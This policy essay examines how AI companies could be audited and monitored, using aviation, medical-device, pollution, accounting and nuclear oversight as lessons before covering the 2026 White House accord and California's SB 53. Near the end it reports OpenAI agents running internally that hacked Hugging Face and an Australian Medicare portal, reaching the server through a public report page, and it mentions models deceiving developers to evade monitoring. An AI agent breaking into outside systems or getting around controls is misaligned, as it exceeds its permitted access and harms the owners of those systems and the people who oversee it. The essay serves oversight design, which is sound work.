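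The version of MCAS that Boeing first described to the FAA activated only in rare high-speed manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it could move the stabiliser repeatedly, by 2.5 degrees at a time. A false reading from a single sensor could trigger it.

Boeing did not send the FAA a revised safety assessment. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Around the time of the change, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed.

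On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta triggered MCAS repeatedly until the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. That December, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA grounded it two days later, after most other countries had.

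### What the congressional inquiry found

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and reported in September 2020. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and what it called "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Several of its findings concern delegation:

- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the agency.
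- Boeing learned in 2017 that a warning light for disagreement between the sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft. It did not tell the FAA or the airlines until after the Lion Air crash.
- When Boeing surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA in 2016, 39% of those who answered had felt undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they reported it.
- FAA managers had overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected to the specialists' safety demands.

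The last finding complicates the case against delegation, because those officials worked for the government. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary reported in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and the FAA should keep it. Its view had some merit, since FAA engineers who relied on Boeing's description of MCAS would have been wrong about the system no matter who signed the approval. The FAA's main weakness was that it had too few experts in the right places to notice that the description was out of date.

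### What has changed since the crashes

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires the FAA to approve individual members of a manufacturer's certification unit, and managers who interfere with their work can face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS. Before delegating work on critical design features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react.

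Boeing also redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, with less force than the pilot can apply. The MAX returned to service in the United States in late 2020.

The conflict of interest remained. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's managers could still retaliate against members of the unit, for example through pay and the order of layoffs. In January 2024 a piece of the fuselage had blown off a MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts, and accident investigators later faulted both Boeing and the FAA's supervision.

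In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume part of this work, with Boeing and FAA inspectors issuing the certificates in alternate weeks. It had also renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years, so delegation continues in 2026 with more supervision.

An AI company's employees would be under even more pressure if they checked models for a regulator. Many own shares in the company, which could lose value if a release is delayed. Their knowledge is still useful, and a regulator should ask them to run tests and explain results. But some government experts need to work alongside them and talk to them without a manager present. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations its own inspectors at power plants, and moves them on after a few years. The regulator also needs prompt notice of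 changes, such as when a company gives a model new tools after examiners have read its safety case. Boeing made a similar change when it strengthened MCAS after regulators had reviewed an earlier version.

### PIP breast implants and Europe's private certifiers

Outside auditors avoid the problem of employees checking their own employer, but the company usually still pays them. In the EU, private certifiers called notified bodies approve many medical devices, and the manufacturer chooses and pays the certifier. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants with the approval of the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. From 2001, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared.

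TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave PIP's staff time to hide the evidence. It did not examine the implants or the purchase records. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, roughly 300,000 or more women had received PIP implants.

In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or examine devices, but had to act if they saw signs of a problem. TÜV Rheinland may therefore have done most of what the rules required, though French courts later found it negligent.

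New EU rules for medical devices, which have applied since 2021, require certifiers to make a surprise visit at least once every five years and to test samples. They also set stricter standards for certifiers, though manufacturers still choose and pay them. Far fewer certifiers qualified at first, and the resulting queue was so long that the EU gave manufacturers of existing devices until as late as 2028 to comply. An AI regulator that suddenly requires audits could run into the same shortage.

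### The Gujarat experiment

It is hard to tell from PIP alone whether one certifier was careless or the arrangement was at fault. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that gives much better evidence. Every year, each factory in the study had to hire an auditor, who measured its air and water pollution on three visits and sent the results to the factory and the state regulator.

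The regulator certified the auditors and could strike them off for false reports, and no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors evidently did not take them all.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different system, which ran for two years from 2009:

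- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
- **Central payment.** A common pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees per factory.
- **Re-checks.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

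The researchers also had engineers re-check some of the factories under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Auditors had reported that 7% of these factories were over the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke, but the re-checks found that 59% were. A suspiciously high share of the auditors' readings, 73%, fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the re-check readings.

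Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new system cut false reports by about 80%, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. This difference partly reflects a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

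Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator was much more likely to act against them. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed what factories did only where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

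The experiment cannot show how much each part of the new system contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests the pay had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts also depend on each other. A factory could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody re-checked the readings, and re-checks are a weak deterrent if auditors still win business by being lenient.

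Suppose a company chooses its own auditor, a lenient report would win that auditor future contracts worth $5 million, and re-checks catch one such report in five. The penalty for leniency must then exceed $25 million to deter the auditor. If someone else assigns the auditors, leniency wins no contracts, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

In 2015 Gujarat's regulator reformed its audit system and required auditors to be assigned at random, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The results may not carry over fully to AI, because two competent teams could test the same model and honestly disagree, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. Re-checks of AI audits would work best on narrower matters, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it reported and whether another team gets the same results from the same version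 of the model.

### Supervising financial auditors after Enron

The United States tried a different remedy for its financial auditors. The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Until the collapse, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another.

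The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body under the Securities and Exchange Commission. The board sets standards for auditors, inspects samples of their work, and can fine or ban them. Listed companies pay most of the compulsory levy that funds it. The act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

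Congress did not change the basic arrangement, and companies still choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but the law did not require it.

The board has probably improved audits. In 2016 the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors whose governments let the board inspect them with those whose governments did not. The auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail or that its financial controls were weak. The board's inspectors still found serious gaps in the evidence for 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. They pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

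Audit firms also have a reason to find out what the inspectors will look at. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its senior staff obtained the board's confidential lists of audits due for inspection and, in some cases, improved the paperwork beforehand. Several people involved had previously worked for the board. An AI regulator would need to guard its list of re-checks and its private test questions against similar leaks.

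### Four levels of assurance for AI audits

An audit of an AI company can range from a few weeks of queries to years of supervision. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels, which grade how much certainty an audit gives. The level depends on what the auditors can see and how much they rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they can still miss | Rough cost | When it could be ready, as of January 2026 |
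| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: Limited | Test one system for a few weeks or months, relying heavily on the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice, and anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 | Already possible |
| 2: Moderate | Spend months repeating some of the company's tests, reading records and interviewing staff | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
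| 3: High | Monitor the whole company for years, with authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: Very high | Verify continuously, with surprise inspections and checks on the computer hardware | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all frontier AI, and auditors had already tried it when the proposal appeared. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It depended on companies and auditors agreeing on standard methods and on ways to protect trade secrets. Their dates for the top two levels were based on the assumption that large investments would begin soon. Both levels needed technology that did not yet exist in usable form, such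 as tamper-proof records of what a company's chips have computed.

Readers can use the levels to judge what a clean report rules out. Second-level auditors might well have noticed that Boeing's documents described an old version of MCAS, because they compare documents with practice. But they would probably have missed the fraud at PIP, because they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A clean report at either of the lower levels is therefore weak evidence that an AI company isn't hiding a dangerous model.

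Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company. Auditors who check only its best-known product may miss a riskier system, such as an internal tool with wider permissions.

The companies concerned can easily afford audits, since a $1 million audit would take 0.01% of the revenue of a developer with $10 billion in revenue. Finding qualified people is much harder. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety, and that two of the best-known evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, had no more than about 50 and 20 staff respectively.

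### Who should pay AI auditors

Philanthropists and AI companies pay for most outside assessments. The companies take part voluntarily and negotiate the terms, often confidentially. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a company may hesitate to criticise it, because the company can refuse access to its next model.

Brundage and colleagues recommend rules to limit these pressures. An auditor's fee should not depend on its findings, and auditors should disclose their financial ties and sell no consulting to the companies they audit. Lead auditors should own no shares in those companies. People who move between AI companies and audit firms should wait before working on an audit that involves their former employer, although a strict rule might exclude many of the few qualified people.

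Other industries also commonly limit the share of an auditor's income that can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. This limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI because there are so few developers. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would get about 17% of its income from each.

It would be better if the companies did not hire the auditors at all. Brundage and colleagues list several other possible sources of money:

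- **A levy or a pool run by the regulator.** This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, especially if the regulator also assigns the auditors. It needs either a law or an agreement among competitors.
- **Insurers.** They lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they want accurate audits. But they cover only losses that someone can claim for.
- **Business customers.** Hospitals or banks could pay for audits of the models they use. They would have less reason to pay for checks on models that a company keeps for itself.

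Brundage and colleagues do not choose between these because there is little evidence on how well each works. They call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They also want a body modelled on the accounting board to accredit AI auditors and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits. Its cost estimates therefore deserve some caution, though its advice on independence would also restrict those organisations.

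### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term the administration now uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during training and in use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
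2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

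The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
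| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to have independent directors check whether the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the last commitment is only that each company "will aim" to have the committee meet.

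The accord does improve on what came before. Six competitors have publicly accepted that outsiders should check their controls, and journalists can find out in January whether each has hired an auditor. A board committee that receives a critical report will also find it harder to claim that it did not know about the problems.

In other ways these audits will have fewer safeguards than the ones that failed in Gujarat. There, the law required the audits, the state certified the auditors, and every report went to a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor and the reports go to its board. None of the five commitments sets an assurance level or requires anyone to publish the findings. The companies are also likely to choose auditors they already know, because the deadline is only four weeks after the meeting.

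A member of the public who hears in January that all six companies have hired auditors will know very little about how safe their models are. They would learn more from knowing who chose each auditor, what it was allowed to see, and whether it can publish its findings without the company's consent.

### The case for private auditing

Private audit firms can pay more than governments and hire faster. Their staff see inside several companies, so they can spot when one does something much worse than its competitors. The firms can work across borders, which a national inspector usually cannot do without permission. A government that relies on many auditors has less opportunity to use safety reviews to punish a company it dislikes.

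Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that auditing would give companies a financial reason to be safe without waiting for a new law. Many large businesses hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. If auditors measured those risks, customers could avoid unsafe products, investors could invest elsewhere, and insurers could charge more. The paper's example is commercial property, where rising insurance premiums led owners to install new roofs and make other improvements that reduced storm damage.

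Property insurers, however, have decades of storm records and can check whether a roof leaks. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that insurers struggle to assess opaque AI systems, and that a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from many industries at once. They do not think market forces alone can protect society.

### The case against relying on it

Customers, investors and insurers care mainly about losses they would bear themselves. If an AI model helps a criminal attack a hospital that never bought it, the developer's customers may lose nothing. A market for audits will therefore tend to produce too little checking of the dangers that most concern outsiders, unless the law makes developers liable for the resulting harm.

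A private auditor also cannot stop a release, so even an honest audit may change little unless a regulator acts on bad reports. The mild response of Gujarat's moderate polluters suggests as much.

Governments might also use private auditing as a reason not to build the expertise they need to supervise the auditors. The regulator could then know as little about a model as the FAA's engineers knew about MCAS. Of the bills before Congress, two rely on independent verifiers and the SAFE AI Act relies on government evaluators.

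Evidence from other industries suggests that private auditors could do much of the routine work, provided the regulator assigns them, controls their pay and repeats some of their tests. The regulator would then need fewer experts of its own. Suppose six developers each need four audits a year, and a thorough audit takes six people two months. Government staff would need 24 person-years to do all 24 audits, but only about five person-years to repeat a random one in five, as in Gujarat.

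A government could afford to pay five people well, but they could not cover every speciality from biology to computer security, so the real number would be higher. The regulator should also use its own staff to examine the most dangerous models from the start, because a re-check that exposes a false report weeks after release may come too late.

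## Monitoring systems after release and inside companies

A regulator's approval covers the version of an AI system that examiners tested, but the system in use can change within weeks. Even without retraining the model, a company may connect it to email, rewrite its standing instructions or loosen a filter that blocked too many harmless requests. Uses can also change, for example when hospital staff start summarising patients' notes with a system that examiners tested as a writing assistant.

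Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they recommend checking some things more often than others. Management and safety culture change slowly, so an occasional in-depth review is enough. A new release or a serious incident should trigger a separate review. Software settings and a model's responses can change at any time, and only automated checks can keep up with them.

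Much of the risk also comes from models used inside the company, which may have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get. Models can run code and reach the internet while the company is still training or testing them. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face and the Australian government portal in the summer of 2026 were running internally, so a regulator that monitored only products on sale would have had no warning of either hack.

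### Monitoring tools and their blind spots

Regulators in other industries rely on seven main tools, all of which an AI regulator could use.

| Tool | What it catches | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduled inspection | Slow decline, such as poor records or skipped checks | Anything that starts and ends between visits, or that staff hide for the day |
| Review triggered by a change | Dangers from a new version, tool or use | Changes that the company considers too small to mention |
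| Automated checks | Fast or frequent faults of a known kind | Unfamiliar faults, and rare ones buried among false alarms |
| Incident reports | Harm that the company has noticed | Harm that nobody noticed, or that the law does not define as an incident |
| Near-miss reports | Weaknesses that have not hurt anyone yet | Events that staff are too frightened or too busy to report |
| Protected whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Faults that no employee knows about |
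| Inspectors stationed on site | Everyday practice, and worries that staff mention in passing | Faults outside the inspectors' expertise, or ones they have grown used to |

For scheduled inspections, the quality of each visit matters as well as the interval between visits. If inspectors come every T months and spot a given fault with probability d each time, the fault lasts on average

T(1/d − 1/2)

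months before they find it. With annual visits, inspectors who never miss the fault take six months on average to find it, and inspectors who miss it half the time take 18.

When only large changes to an AI system trigger a review, much depends on who decides which changes are large enough. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, a large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need new disclosures (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company could make ten small changes that each fall below its threshold but together produce a very different system. A regulator can limit this by requiring a review after a fixed period, even if the company has reported no major change.

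People have to review the alarms that automated monitors raise. Suppose a model is used 100 million times a day and one use in a million is dangerous. A monitor that catches 99% of the dangerous uses and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about 100,000 alarms a day, of which 99 will be real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the company needs about 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. A second automated filter can reduce the number of alarms people have to check, but it will also discard some of the 99 real ones. The regulator should make companies keep records of the alarms, and it should check a sample of those the companies dismissed rather than read every alarm itself.

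### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing inspectors at power plants in 1978 and extended the practice after the Three Mile Island accident the following year. Each site with an operating reactor normally has at least two inspectors. They visit the control room, watch tests, attend the company's meetings and read the list of faults its staff have recorded. Federal rules give them the same access as regular employees and forbid the company to warn its staff that an inspector has arrived. Inspectors must leave a site after at most seven years, so that they do not grow too close to the people they inspect.

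Resident inspectors notice things that documents don't record, such as an engineer dropping a concern after a manager dismisses it. Specialists from regional offices also visit, because two resident inspectors cannot be experts in everything from welding to computer security.

Since 2000 the commission has combined the inspectors' findings with performance indicators that the companies report every quarter. One indicator counts unplanned emergency shutdowns, and it leaves the normal range when a reactor has more than three per 7,000 hours of operation, which is most of a year. Every indicator and every finding gets one of four colours. For most findings about reactor safety, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core:

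| Colour | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage | What follows from a single finding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 | The company fixes the fault under normal inspection |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Inspectors check that the company has understood and fixed the cause |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | A wider inspection looks for related weaknesses |
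| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 | A team examines safety across the plant, and senior officials get involved |

Several white findings can lead to the same scrutiny as one yellow finding. Faults in areas such as security or emergency planning have their own scales, because the effect of these faults on the reactor core is hard to calculate.

The scheme fixes the response to each colour in advance. Officials can argue about how serious a fault is, but once they rate it red, they cannot quietly treat it as white because the company is important or the inspectors are busy.

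### A stuck valve at Browns Ferry

In October 2010, operators at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama were shutting down reactor 1 to refuel it when a valve in a cooling system failed to open because its disc had come away from its stem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that the valve might have been useless since March 2009. The operators' emergency plan for certain fires relied on the cooling line that the valve may have been blocking for those 19 months.

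Specialists at the commission estimated how much the fault had raised the chance of core damage, and the plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), could dispute the estimate. TVA blamed a manufacturing defect. In May 2011 the commission issued a red finding, partly because it judged that better maintenance and testing would have caught the fault. TVA appealed the finding and lost.

The red finding moved the reactor into the second strictest of five levels of oversight. Over the next two years, inspectors examined the plant's maintenance and testing, and how willing its staff were to report problems. The reactor did not return to normal oversight until early 2014, long after workers had repaired the valve, because the commission also wanted evidence that TVA had corrected the habits that let the fault go unnoticed.

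The scheme responded firmly to a known fault, but the resident inspectors had not found it despite being at the plant for the whole 19 months. Inspectors also missed a worse fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, discovered in March 2002. Leaking acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the cooling water. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2004 that the commission had considered Davis-Besse a good performer and had therefore inspected it less and asked fewer questions. More checking might have shown that this rating was wrong.

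An AI regulator could copy the fixed responses more easily than the colours. Nuclear engineers have spent decades building models that estimate how likely a single valve failure is to cause core damage, and AI has no accepted equivalent. A regulator could still decide in advance how to respond to problems that can be assessed without such a model. For example, a late incident report could automatically lead to an inspection of how the company finds and records incidents.

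### Pressure for lighter nuclear inspection

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to look for more efficient ways to inspect reactors. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to revise the colour-coded scheme and its security rules to remove unnecessary burdens and concentrate on credible risks. The final rules were due by November 2026.

Some cuts to inspection may be harmless, since inspectors waste time if they keep re-checking equipment that never fails. But fewer hours of inspection also produce fewer findings, so it is hard to tell whether a plant with all green ratings is safe or whether nobody looked for problems. Anyone comparing ratings before and after the cuts will need to know how many hours the inspectors worked.

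### Confidential reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Its crew had misunderstood what an air traffic controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

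The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975 and promised some protection from punishment. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began receiving the reports instead. The FAA still pays for most of the programme, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. Analysts read it and may phone the sender with questions. If they see an urgent danger, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert whoever can fix it. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the sender's name, and add the account to a public database.

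The programme protects reporters in two ways:

- **Confidentiality.** The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone. Accidents and crimes fall outside the programme, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached.
- **No penalty.** If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. The violation must have been unintentional, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The person must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent the report within ten days.

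The programme received about 400 reports a month in its early years and roughly 100,000 a year in recent years. American flying became far safer over the same period. The number of reports depends on the number of dangerous events and on the share that people report. If 1,000 near misses happen in a year and staff report 10% of them, the regulator gets 100 reports. If near misses then fall by 40% to 600 but staff report half of them, the regulator gets 300 reports, three times as many as before.

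A rising number of incident reports can mean that safety is getting worse or that people are reporting more freely. To tell which, a regulator needs a measure that does not depend on anyone's willingness to report, such as radar tracks in aviation or a company's computer logs in AI. It can also look at severity, since people are probably reporting more freely if the new reports are mostly about small slips.

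An AI version of NASA's confidential reporting system for pilots would send near-miss reports to a body that cannot punish anyone. An evaluation institute such as the UK's could receive them, but confidentiality would be harder to provide. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, while only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the incident may be enough to identify the company. Exemption from penalties is also more appropriate for an engineer who made a mistake than for a company that chose to save money on containment. A law could protect engineers who report incidents while leaving their company liable.

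### Protection for whistleblowers

A whistleblower can expose a danger that managers have decided to hide and that their own reporting systems will not report. Whistleblowers can take a large risk by speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after journalists revealed them.

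SB 53 forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The final law covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It does not cover contractors or a product engineer who happens to see an agent leave its test environment. California's general whistleblower law may protect that engineer, but it mainly covers reports of illegal activity, and a dangerous AI practice may be legal.

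A rule that covered everyone who works on a model, including contractors, would probably lead to more mistaken reports. Handling them would take some of the regulator's staff time, but under a narrow rule people would have to work out whether they are covered before they speak up.

### What the law requires AI companies to report

California, New York and the EU have laws on incident reports for frontier AI, but the laws differ in who reports, to whom and how fast.

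| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Large frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| **What they report** | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | Serious incidents and possible remedies |
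| **Who receives the report** | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Deadline** | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Without undue delay |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

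California's 24-hour notice goes to the appropriate authority for the emergency, such as the police. The EU's voluntary code of practice turns "undue delay" into specific deadlines for the companies that sign it. They agree to send a first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five days after a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, within ten days after a death, and within 15 days after other serious harm.

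The definitions matter more than the deadlines. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.
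3. A developer loses control of a model and death or injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

Three of the four require that someone has already been harmed, so the law doesn't cover most near misses. An airline following the same rule would report a crash but not a plane that missed a mountain by 200 feet.

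SB 53 also covers internal deployment. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office. The office receives the company's conclusions, but the law does not require the evidence behind them, so an official who doubts a summary has little to check it against.

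### California's first year

SB 53 is based on the "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to put the approach into practice, explains the reasoning. Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The law relies on companies, which know most about the technology, to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies are supposed to check what the companies disclose.

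Ziosi and colleagues note that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed have since been documented, including models exploiting unknown software flaws and breaking into outside databases. They expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They call the law a critical first step and argue that California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, decide how officials should sort the reports, and build up its capacity to evaluate models. One coauthor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which has to send them. These moves don't discredit the work, but they show how small the field is.

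The approach is more developed in how it trusts companies than in how it verifies what they do. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted this, noting that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Companies also lacked strong habits to build on. CalMatters (2025) cited a Stanford group that studied 13 AI companies and found that only three regularly carried out incident reports.

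The first big test came when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

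In September, the Midas Project, an outside group that monitors AI companies, pointed to a possible breach of the law's publication rules. It said OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. The state's attorney general later subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models, CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Much of the checking in the first year therefore happened as ARI had expected.

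On 18 November, the state published recommendations for a stronger law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists among them wider incident reporting and mandatory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. According to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026), Newsom had also asked officials to consider having auditors work inside the companies. Neither of California's new audit laws requires a developer to accept an audit. Moses adds that a new California law normally takes effect the following January, so a bill passed in 2027 would usually apply from 2028 unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent.

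### The breach of the Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found that it could make the server carry out instructions without a password by sending them through the public page for requesting reports. It read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file.

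The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls an OpenAI agent's intrusion in Australia the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. The agent had reached four Australian government systems in all, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that relays reporting by the Guardian and others.

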